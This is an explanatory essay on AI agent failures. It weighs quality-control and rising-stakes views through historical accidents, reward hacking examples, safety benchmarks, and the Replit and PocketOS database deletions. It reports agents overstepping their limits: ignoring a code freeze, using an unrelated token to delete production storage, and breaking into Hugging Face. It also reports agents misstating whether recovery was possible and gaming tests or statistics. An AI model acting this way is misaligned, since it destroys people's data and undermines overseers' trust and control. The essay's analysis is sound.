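# AI agent failures: ordinary software defects or a growing risk from autonomy?

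## What an AI agent is and two ways to read its failures

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the model signals that the task is done. Simon Willison, a software developer, writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Companies and individuals use agents to write code, analyse data, sort email, manage files and buy things.

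Because an agent acts, its mistakes change things outside the conversation. Agents have deleted companies' live databases, and in 2026 agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some people see such incidents as failures of quality control, in which a company released unreliable software with too much access. Others see them as early cases of a danger that grows as models become more capable and more widely used. Much of this disagreement depends on how an agent works, which is simpler than the word "agent" suggests.

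### From predicted text to executed command

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes how the model computes a probability for each possible next token, draws one at random using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the draw is random, the same input can give different outputs. The model's parameters stay fixed during use, so it keeps no memory of earlier conversations unless other software feeds notes back in.

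Nothing in that procedure accesses a disk or a bank account. The harness, the ordinary code around the model, provides that access. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) says that coupling a model to such software "turns prediction into control". The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name and a description. When the model's output names a tool in a prescribed format, the harness reads that text as a command and runs it.

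The tutorial *What is an agent?* works through a small example. It gives a model two tools, one that lists the files in a folder and one that deletes a file, and asks it to delete all the csv files (a common format for tables of data). The model doesn't know what is in the folder, so it first requests the listing. The harness runs the listing tool and adds the result to the conversation, which shows a.csv, b.csv and three files of program code. It then sends the whole conversation back, because the model retains nothing between calls. The model now requests the deletion of the two csv files. The harness deletes them and adds a value that indicates success. On the last pass, the model requests no tool and reports that two files are gone, and the task ends.

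Commercial agents use the same loop at a larger scale. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, could make hundreds of tool calls before returning control to the user. The conversation grows with every call, and when it passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Robots can use the loop too. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a design in which moving and grasping are tools like any other, but the model may request only one per turn because the consequences of physical actions are hard to predict.

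### The same error as advice and as action

Suppose b.csv holds the only copy of a year's survey answers, and the user who asked for the csv files to be deleted meant only some temporary exports. A chatbot without tools might reply that a.csv and b.csv are safe to delete. The reply is wrong, but the file survives until someone acts on the advice, and the user may well look in the folder first and notice the mistake.

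If the same model has the deletion tool, the same misjudgement produces two tool calls, the harness runs them, and the survey is gone. The model's closing message reports that the job is complete, because the value returned to it shows only that the deletion worked, not whether the file mattered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that over 30 governments and international bodies helped guide, treats agents separately from chatbots mainly because people have fewer chances to step in before an agent does damage.

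The two cases differ in whether the program has an actuator, meaning anything through which it changes the world outside itself. Command lines, payment interfaces, email accounts and motors are all actuators. The deletion tool is an actuator, but the listing tool is not, because it only reads. Some actuators have effects that are easier to undo than others. A backup can restore a deleted file, but as *What is an agent?* points out, such local protections do not help much once an agent sends emails or spends money.

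A permission authorises an agent to use an actuator, or to see some data, in a particular way. Permissions are normally enforced outside the model, in the harness, the operating system or the service the agent is calling. *From Prompt to Harness* (2026) notes that if the harness refuses a request, the model still receives an observation, but the environment does not change. An instruction such as "never delete anything without asking" is more text for the model to take into account when it predicts, and the model may still produce the deletion. If the agent lacks permission to delete, the deletion is blocked whatever the model produces.

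Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the access its present task needs. For the file cleaner, that might mean the right to delete inside one folder of temporary files. Blast radius is the most damage that one wrong action can do with the access the program has. For a cleaner limited to one folder, that is the loss of the folder's contents, but with an administrator's login it may be the loss of every file the company owns, including backups. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep what runs inside it away from other systems, though it may cover less than a user assumes. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox applies to the command-line tool that comes with the product, and tools that users add from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

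The terms above describe what a wrong action can affect, and two more describe why the model chose it. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by a route its designers did not intend. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other government cyber agencies, gives the example of an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime that disables security updates because they require reboots. The agencies call this behaviour specification gaming. Misalignment is a difference between what a model pursues and what its developers or users intended. Bengio and colleagues illustrate one way it arises with an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to that spot rather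 than to collect the coin, but both goals produced the same behaviour during training.

Calling a model misaligned does not imply that it is malicious or aware. Not every bad outcome involves misalignment, either. A model that deletes b.csv may have misread an ambiguous request. An investigator who knows only that the file is missing cannot tell whether the model misread the request or pursued the wrong goal.

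### Defects and hazards

A software defect is behaviour that departs from a specification. If the deletion tool received the name a.csv and removed b.csv, it would have a defect, which a programmer could reproduce, fix and add a test for. A hazard, here, is a state that can lead to harm even if every part works as specified. Bengio and colleagues define a hazard more loosely, as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, but they also describe systems-theoretic process analysis, which fits the narrower sense. It is used to study how parts, people and conditions interact to cause an accident, not only how single components fail.

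The lost survey is a hazard of this kind. The listing tool worked correctly, the deletion tool deleted the files it was given, and the harness passed messages correctly. The harm required a loosely worded request, a single copy of the data, a tool that deletes permanently and no human confirmation step. It is harder to say whether the model itself was defective, because the nearest thing it had to a specification was the user's sentence, which could be read to include b.csv because it is a csv file.

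The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors describe a workplace example. An organisation sets up an agent to install software patches and gives it broad write access to the file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs, which its permissions allow even though the insider is outside the privileged IT group. Every component has done what its configuration allows, and the evidence of an intrusion may be gone.

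In an experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a statistically significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time, while a valid test at the usual threshold would do so about 5% of the time. Even if the agent describes its test accurately and the code has no bug to fix, the result will mislead because the agent chose the test after looking at the data.

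A company that leaves a hazard in place may be as much at fault as one that ships a bug, because looking for hazards before release is part of ordinary engineering. Calling a failure a "hazard" rather than a "defect" therefore does not excuse the company. Official vocabulary does not settle which term to use, since Bengio and colleagues classify both everyday unreliability and the hypothetical loss of human control over AI as "malfunctions".

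### The quality-control view and the rising-stakes view

The quality-control view holds that agent failures are engineering and management defects, which known methods can prevent and for which the company is responsible. Its best argument is that the less predictable a model is, the stronger the company's duty to contain it. Developers know that models make mistakes and that the same prompt can produce different actions. Engineers have long built dependable systems from unreliable parts by limiting what a failing part can affect, and developers can do the same by restricting an agent's permissions. An agent cannot delete a database that nobody gave it access to. A company that says a failure surprised it is therefore admitting negligence. The six cyber agencies write that AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems" and want organisations to manage them within existing security frameworks.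 *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls recent failures "systematic symptoms of evaluation gaps", which means that better measurement before release should expose them. On this view, talk of autonomy mostly obscures who is responsible. The essay *Much Ado About Autonomy* argues that today's agents run on credentials and permissions they inherit from the people who deploy them, and that a computer cannot be the accountable owner of a decision.

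On the rising-stakes view, agent failures become more consequential, and harder to prevent by known methods, as capability and deployment increase. Least privilege, which limits a program to the access it needs, works best when someone can list those needs in advance, but people buy agents largely to avoid writing that list. As agents become more capable, it becomes worthwhile to give them longer tasks and wider access, and they can find more ways to reach a goal, including ways around a control. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in the feedback that trains them, and they warn that competition can push companies to cut back on safeguards. Better reliability does not necessarily offset these risks, because expected harm is the number of actions, times the share that go wrong, times the average damage from each. An agent that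 errs a tenth as often but does a hundred times the work makes ten times as many errors. Use is certainly growing. Gunsilius and colleagues cite an estimate that annualised spending on AI coding applications reached $34 billion by September 2026, against about $4.4 billion in 2025. Even the cyber agencies, which want AI security handled within ordinary IT security, describe cascading failures that emerge "not from a single bug" but from the way agents, tools and autonomous behaviour fit together.

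### Three questions that often run together

Arguments between the two camps tend to slide among three questions, and evidence on one often passes for an answer to another.

- Who is responsible? This is a question of law and ethics, about who chose to deploy the agent, who gave it access and who ought to pay.
- Would known controls have prevented the harm? This is a question about one past event. An investigator can answer it by asking whether a narrower permission, a sandbox, a confirmation step or a backup would have stopped the damage.
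- Does the danger grow with capability? This is a question about a trend. It needs comparisons across models and over time, and a single incident can hardly answer it.

A company can be responsible for a failure that a known control would have prevented, and the danger can still grow as models improve. Suppose a company let the file cleaner delete anything on a shared server. The company chose that access, so it is responsible. Limiting the agent to one temporary folder would have saved the survey, so a known control would have worked. But a more capable model with the same access could take on larger jobs, issue more commands between human checks and find more ways to do damage, so the danger may still grow. Other combinations are also possible. A court might hold a company liable for harm that no known control would have stopped, and a preventable accident might involve a weakness that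 better models no longer have.

The two views do conflict over whether known controls will keep working. A folder permission stops a model that misreads a request, but it may not stop one that can find and exploit a flaw in the software enforcing the permission. If engineers can strengthen controls as fast as models improve, the quality-control view remains mostly correct even as the stakes rise. If they cannot, the company may remain just as responsible, but using the known methods will no longer be enough to prevent the harm.

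## Automated accidents and the first language-model agents, to 2024

Programs that act without waiting for a person caused serious harm long before anyone connected a language model to a tool. Three cases are unusually well documented: a radiation machine that overdosed patients in the 1980s, a stock market crash that began and ended within an hour in 2010, and a trading firm that lost $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended orders in 2012. The programs followed fixed instructions and did not learn from experience or work out their own methods. These accidents therefore provide a baseline for the damage a program with powerful controls can do without autonomy in the modern sense.

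### The Therac-25 overdoses

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer, and installed eleven of them in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, they gave six people massive overdoses of radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files.

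The machine treated shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays, which it made by firing the electrons at a target. Leveson's *Medical Devices* (1995) explains that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current because a filter in the beam's path absorbed so much of the output. A rotating turntable moved the right equipment into the path for each mode. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, it reached the patient at full strength.

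On March 21, 1986, an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She quickly moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed return through the remaining fields and started the beam. The software ran several tasks at once. One had already read the X-ray setting and begun to adjust the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds, and it did not read the setting again. Another task picked up the correction and turned the turntable to the electron position. No part of the program checked that the settings matched the turntable position, so the machine fired with X-ray settings and electron equipment.

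The screen then showed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain, and a dose reading that was far too low because the beam had saturated the sensors. The operator was used to frequent, harmless pauses, so she pressed the key to proceed. The prescription was for 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation, but later simulations put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads. The man died five months after the overdose. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault and said the machine could not overdose anyone. The hospital put it back into service, and within a week the same error gave a second man a fatal dose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they found that the overdose depended on how fast she edited the prescription.

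The immediate fault was this timing error in the data-entry code, but the design also included too little outside the software that could keep the beam off. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which physically prevent a dangerous state. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks. The Therac-20 turned out to contain the same error. Leveson and Turner report that new students at the University of Chicago edited the settings in odd ways and blew fuses up to three times a week, but the circuits kept the beam off and no patient was harmed. Accident research rarely offers such a nearly controlled comparison. It favours the quality-control view, because a well-known kind of safety device kept an error that was deadly in the Therac-25 from harming patients in the Therac-20.

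AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors. It gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the figure. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company blamed a small switch, changed it and told users that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude, but four more patients later received overdoses.

### Leveson and Perrow on why systems fail

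Leveson and Turner object to explanations that stop at the software error, because "there will always be another bug". They argue that most accidents are system accidents, which arise from interactions among components and activities, even if each component works as intended. The Therac software was highly reliable. It had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and AECL took that record as proof of safety. But the same code was safe on one machine and lethal on another, so safety depended on the whole machine and how people used it.

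Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed the systems-theoretic process analysis mentioned earlier, took the argument further in a thirty-year retrospective, *The Therac-25* (2017). She writes that almost all software-related accidents involve flawed requirements rather than coding errors, which makes the Therac-25 an exception. Usually, the program does what its specification requires, but the specification omits an important condition, so checking the program against the specification cannot reveal the problem.

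She does not conclude that accidents are unavoidable. She cites the success of SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which bases decisions only on facts that someone can verify by observation, measurement or test, and not on estimated probabilities of future failure. Before the programme began in 1963, the Navy had been losing a submarine every three years on average. In the 54 years after that, it lost none that the programme covered. Other things changed over those decades too, but the record is hard to reconcile with the idea that complex machines must eventually fail catastrophically.

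The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) in response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled will have some serious accidents however carefully people run it. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads to the next so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can step in. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, not because they happen often. Extra safety devices may not help, since each adds parts that can interact. The remedies are to simplify the system, loosen its coupling, or give up the technology.

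Critics say the theory is hard to test because almost any system looks complex and tightly coupled after it has failed. The Therac-20 also poses a problem for the theory, since its protective circuits were extra devices and they worked. Leveson and Perrow agree that testing each part separately is not enough, but disagree about whether better design can prevent the failures that such testing misses. Leveson thinks it can, and the quality-control view of AI agents depends on her being right.

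### Two failures in automated markets

On May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The trader could have sold them as a block or managed the sale personally but chose an algorithm, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The algorithm's target was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", according to a joint report by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

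The 9% rule made sense only if heavy trading meant many willing buyers. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell within seconds, absorbed some of the first contracts and then passed them among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the regulators' figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. These trades counted as volume, so the algorithm's target could rise when hardly anyone new was buying. By 2:45:28 p.m. New York time, buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of the morning's level. The exchange's software then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied, and by 3:08 they had nearly recovered. Meanwhile, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities had gone through at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes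 earlier.

The fault in the selling algorithm was that it had no price limit. The algorithm did what the trader had set it to do, so this was not a bug. The high-frequency traders' programs did not break down either. Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every account in the E-mini market and found that these traders' pattern of buying and selling did not change when prices fell. The market as a whole lacked the capacity to absorb the sale. The short-term intermediaries' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, against an order for 75,000, and no rule obliged any of them to keep buying. Analysts still disagree about how the sale did its damage. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund never placed orders designed to trade at once, while another study found that half of its orders were.

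The flash crash fits Perrow's description better than the Therac-25 does, because programs that each worked together produced, within minutes, a collapse that none of their owners had planned. Yet the first effective response was a simple control that the exchange already had, a five-second trading pause, which loosens a tightly coupled system. The pause did not apply to every market, and some shares kept falling after the E-mini began to recover.

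Knight Capital's loss on August 1, 2012, had a plainer cause, described in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight had written new code for its order router, the program that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted, and it reused the software switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. When orders arrived with the switch on, the eighth server ran Power Peg.

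Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold the amount a customer wanted. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that made this possible without retesting the function, so the server now kept sending orders after reaching that amount. Knight made 4 million trades in 45 minutes from 212 customer orders, covering 397 million shares, and lost over $460 million on the positions.

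The immediate fault was the missed server, but the SEC focused mostly on Knight's controls and procedures. No second person checked the installation. No control compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so they tried to repair it while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, and those servers then began to run Power Peg too.

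Knight knew about the controls it lacked. Other groups in the firm had written installation procedures, and one had automatic shutdown for some strategies when losses passed a limit. Ten months earlier, a trading desk had lost nearly $7.5 million by using test data in live trading, and Knight had fixed only that exact problem. The SEC judged that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the disaster. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013). This is the strongest kind of evidence for the quality-control view. But the SEC also wrote in its order that the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event", which supports part of the rising-stakes view. A faster router with the same defect does more damage before anyone can react, whether or not the program is intelligent.

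### The boat race and "Concrete Problems"

Leveson's point about flawed requirements has a close counterpart in machine learning, where the requirement is often a number for a program to maximise. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Researchers also call such a program an agent, whether or not it contains a language model.

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The researchers wanted it to finish the race but rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course. DeepMind (2020) explains that this reward changed the best strategy to circling and hitting the same blocks repeatedly. The boat never finished the race, but OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* reports that it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The game counted points correctly and the learning method worked; the fault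 was in the designers' use of points as a stand-in for racing. OpenAI called this a general issue with reinforcement learning and also a breach of the basic engineering principle that systems should be reliable and predictable, so either side of the debate could cite the case.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) set out terms for such failures in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their running example is a robot that cleans offices. If the robot knocks over a vase to take the quickest route, because its reward ignores vases, the damage is a negative side effect. A designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but nobody can list everything in an office that a robot might damage.

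One general solution is to penalise change itself. The designer could subtract from the robot's reward some measure of how much the room differs from its starting state. A robot trained in this way would also resist changes that people make. The designer might instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing can be dangerous if, for example, the robot is carrying a heavy box.

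"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggests penalising influence, so that a robot avoids bringing a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it has no plan to use the water there. This resembles least privilege, except that the robot has to learn the restraint and no outside permission enforces it. Influence is also hard to measure. Empowerment, one standard measure, counts how much information an agent's choices can transmit to its surroundings. A button that cuts the power to a million homes scores only one bit, because the measure counts the two choices, to press it or not, and ignores the scale of the damage.

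*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) adds that an agent can avoid side effects only if it understands the value of everything around it in relation to its goal. If so, more capable agents should be better at avoiding them. A language model trained on vast amounts of human writing has a far better idea of what people mind losing than the robot of 2016 would have had, but it might still alter or delete a file that it can tell is important.

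Amodei and colleagues describe many forms of reward hacking, the boat's failure. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. If the reward depends on how much bleach it uses, it might pour the bleach down the drain. They argue that these errors have common causes, in answer to the objection that such cases merely show individual designers' incompetence. That objection is an early version of the quality-control view. One such cause is that designers can often reward only what they can measure, and a measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions may stop doing so once a program pursues it hard. They also expect the number of workable hacks to grow as agents become more complex, just as larger programs have more bugs.

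Even so, the remedies they propose include ordinary engineering, such as testing, formal verification and a sandbox around the reward signal. They concede that these problems might not occur in the simple systems of the time, or that developers could correct them before they did much harm. They worry about the trend, especially the shift from systems that only recommend to systems that exert direct control. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly holds that some general software safety engineering applies to AI but that developers cannot rely on it alone. The evidence in 2016 came mostly from games and thought experiments, whereas ten years later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and reached the answers to a test they were taking.

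### Language models get tools

Language models brought this research problem into ordinary software. In March 2023 OpenAI introduced plugins, which let ChatGPT use outside services, for example to order groceries. That month the developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, an open-source program that ran GPT-4 in a loop. A user typed in a few goals, and Auto-GPT generated its own steps, searched the web, wrote files and ran code. By default it asked for approval before each command, but a "continuous mode" let it run commands without asking.

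Auto-GPT attracted enormous interest, but its failures were mostly mundane. Users found that it repeated steps, lost track of what it had already done and ran up charges for the model without finishing the job. An agent that cannot complete a task rarely gets far enough to do serious damage, so Auto-GPT's incompetence offered some protection that would be lost with more capable agents.

Later in 2023, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues built ToolEmu to look for dangerous failures without risking real accounts or files. A second language model simulates the agent's tools. When the agent calls a banking tool, for example, this model reads the tool's description and writes a response that real software might return. Another model then reads the whole exchange and judges whether the agent did something risky. The test set had 36 toolkits, including email, banking and a command line, and 144 test cases.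 In these cases the user meant no harm but left out important details, as in the earlier request to delete the csv files.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the safest agent tested with ToolEmu failed in 23.9% of cases. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu flagged to be realistic. If that share also held for the safest agent, it genuinely failed in about one case in six. Ruan and colleagues wrote the cases to expose mistakes, so the results don't show how often agents fail in everyday use, and the models of 2023 are long out of date. But the experiment showed that an agent could cause harm without an attacker, a malicious user or a broken tool.

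Li and colleagues count two benchmarks for agent safety from 2023 and 40 by early 2026. Many of the later ones test for something other than accidents. AgentHarm tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks, and GPT-4o completed 48 to 55% of them even though the testers did not try to defeat its safeguards. InjecAgent hides hostile instructions in the data that an agent reads, and GPT-4 was vulnerable 24 to 47% of the time. These percentages can't be combined with ToolEmu's to show a trend, because the benchmarks measure different kinds of failure.

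The benchmarks also don't agree on which models are safest. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's *W*, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). They got 0.10, which gives no evidence that the rankings agree. A company that picks an agent by one safety score may therefore learn little about how it handles other risks.

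### Two early warnings

A month before plugins and Auto-GPT appeared, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, argued that researchers should anticipate the harms of such systems. They treat agency as a matter of degree and name four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination:

- underspecification, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so;
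- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human in between;
- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if pursuing a measurable objective;
- long-term planning, the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time.

By these criteria, Knight's router had a very direct impact but almost no underspecification, because programmers had written out each step. Chan and colleagues make the same point about factory robots, which work without supervision but only within narrow limits. An agent with a command line and a one-sentence request rates high on both directness of impact and underspecification. Chan and colleagues treat agency as "distinct from mistakes or bugs", which puts them close to the rising-stakes view.

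Some scholars reply that machine agency is a myth which hides the people responsible. Chan and colleagues share the concern about responsibility but reject the claim that machine agency is a myth. They point out that an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, without anyone denying that the employee acted. They add that if people define machine agency as impossible, they will not notice when they are handing over their own agency. Their argument was a forecast, and they said that the systems they had in mind were not yet in wide public use.

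By October 2024 such systems were on sale. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, had just called in *The Atlantic* for controls on AI agents. *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024) traces the worry to older programs that people set running and forgot. In one of its stories, two booksellers on Amazon used software that set prices automatically. One program charged 99% of the other's price, and the other charged roughly 30% more than the first. Each rule was sensible by itself, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.29 in every round. At that rate, a $20 book passes $2 million in 46 rounds. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed when the price was already in the millions.

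Zittrain warns that an agent with a broad goal may choose means its user would never have approved, and that it may meet other agents its designers did not plan for. When agents act across company boundaries, no single company has to bear the risk. In the Knight case, by contrast, one firm owned the router, suffered most of the loss and answered to a regulator.

He wanted machines to get the user's approval before acting, but admitted that people grant permissions without thinking, much as the operator in Tyler pressed the key to proceed. Operators of critical infrastructure have traditionally used an air gap, where a system is kept off the internet and a person carries information in and out. An agent behind an air gap could not send emails, make purchases or log in to other systems, which is what people buy agents to do.

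## Agents delete data and take unwanted actions online, 2025 to 2026

By the summer of 2025, people could buy an agent that built a working application from a description in plain English and put it on the internet. To do this, the agent needs to be able to write files, run commands and change databases. In two cases over the following year, an agent deleted a customer's production database, which holds live business data. Both customers got their data back, and enough of the people involved described what happened that the events can be reconstructed in some detail.

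### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Replit runs a website where people build and host software with the help of an agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the business software industry, spent more than 100 hours making an app there. He described what he wanted and left the code to the agent, a practice called "vibe coding". The Stack reports that the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

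By the eighth day Lemkin was complaining of unrequested changes and invented data, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software, and his instructions to the agent included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters.

On the ninth day he discovered that the agent had deleted the database. According to SaaStr's reconstruction, the agent queried the database, got empty results and then ran destructive commands. The app used a single database for testing and live data, so the commands deleted the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. SaaStr concedes that it had never imagined testing and live data would share a database.

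When Lemkin asked about getting the data back, the agent replied that Replit's rollback function, which returns an app to an earlier state, would not work and that it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described the rollback function as covering database changes, but according to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on the subject.

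Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never be possible, Fortune reported. Replit began giving apps separate databases for development and production, and Masad promised a planning mode in which users could talk to the agent without risking their code. Replit now says in its documentation that the agent's sessions connect to the development database. For most apps, the agent can still view live data through a read-only copy.

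Masad's reply confirms the deletion, but the evidence for the order of events and the wording of the instructions comes from what Lemkin chose to post. The Stack notes that he never published his full prompts. It also doubts that a quickly built experiment should be called a production system.

Four ordinary controls could have protected Lemkin's data.

| Control | In Lemkin's app | Would it have stopped the loss? |
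|---|---|---|
| Separate environments | Testing and live use shared one database | Yes. The commands would have deleted only test data |
| Narrow credentials | The agent could change live data | Yes. Read-only access would have blocked the deletion |
| Confirmation before destructive calls | Lemkin demanded it in writing, but no software enforced it | Yes, provided Lemkin read the request and refused it |
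| Backups held apart | Replit had backups and a rollback function | No, but they made the loss temporary |

The first control matters most because the second depends on it. With only one database, read-only access would have prevented the agent from building the app. Separate databases also work when nobody is paying attention, unlike a confirmation step. SaaStr was less impressed by the planning mode, which would let a user discuss ideas safely but would not truly enforce a freeze.

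### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

Nine months later, PocketOS lost its production database even though it had a separate test environment. The company sells software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It rented its servers and storage from Railway, a cloud provider, and wrote code with Cursor, a programming agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The company's founder, Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Both his post and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* date the deletion to Friday, April 24, 2026.

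Crane's account, together with Railway's, gives this sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the software for trying out changes. It ran into a credential that did not match.
2. To fix this, it set out to delete a Railway volume, a unit of storage that can hold a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. Railway accepts such commands only with a token, a string of characters that works like a password. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web addresses for its services.
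4. The agent sent a single deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs give Railway commands.
5. Railway's software accepted the token, which was valid for everything in the account, and deleted the volume at once. The volume held the production data, and the backups that PocketOS knew about disappeared with it. Crane puts the time at nine seconds.

The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that no longer had any record of them. Crane restored a backup that was three months old and spent the day helping customers rebuild later bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

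Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that Crane announced on April 27 that Railway had recovered the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, Railway's head of solutions, writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer has all its data back. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer sets up backups, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on screen. Crane's first post, which many people read as an account of permanent loss, predates the recovery.

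Crane accused Cursor of advertising safeguards that did not work and Railway of unsafe design, and he put off discussing the responsibility of the model's maker. He accepted part of the blame in a reply quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026), saying, "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." But he also compared PocketOS to a driver whose airbags turn out not to exist. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied to him that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time the data was recovered, and Anthropic had not answered Live Science's request for comment.

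According to Abdelwahab, the API carried out any command that came with a valid token, as it always had. Railway's dashboard, the website for managing projects, gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the API had no such delay. Railway added one within a week, and its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated May 1, says that the PocketOS deletion prompted the change.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token effectively has full powers and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, but admits that this option was not obvious when creating a token. The claims are partly compatible, because Abdelwahab lists no ordinary token limited by type of action, such as one that can change web addresses but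 not delete storage. PocketOS could have limited its token to one environment, but if it had chosen production because the web addresses were in use there, the agent might still have been able to delete the production volume.

| Control | At PocketOS | Would it have stopped the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate environments | PocketOS had a staging environment, but the token also worked outside it | Yes, if the agent had been unable to reach production from staging |
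| Narrow credentials | The token covered the whole account | Yes, if limited to staging or to web addresses |
| Confirmation before destructive calls | The API required none | Yes, if a person had to give it and the agent could not |
| Delayed deletion | 48 hours in the dashboard, none in the API | No, but Crane could have undone the deletion the same afternoon |
| Backups held apart | The backups PocketOS knew about went with the volume, but Railway had others elsewhere | No, but the distant copies ended the loss after three days |

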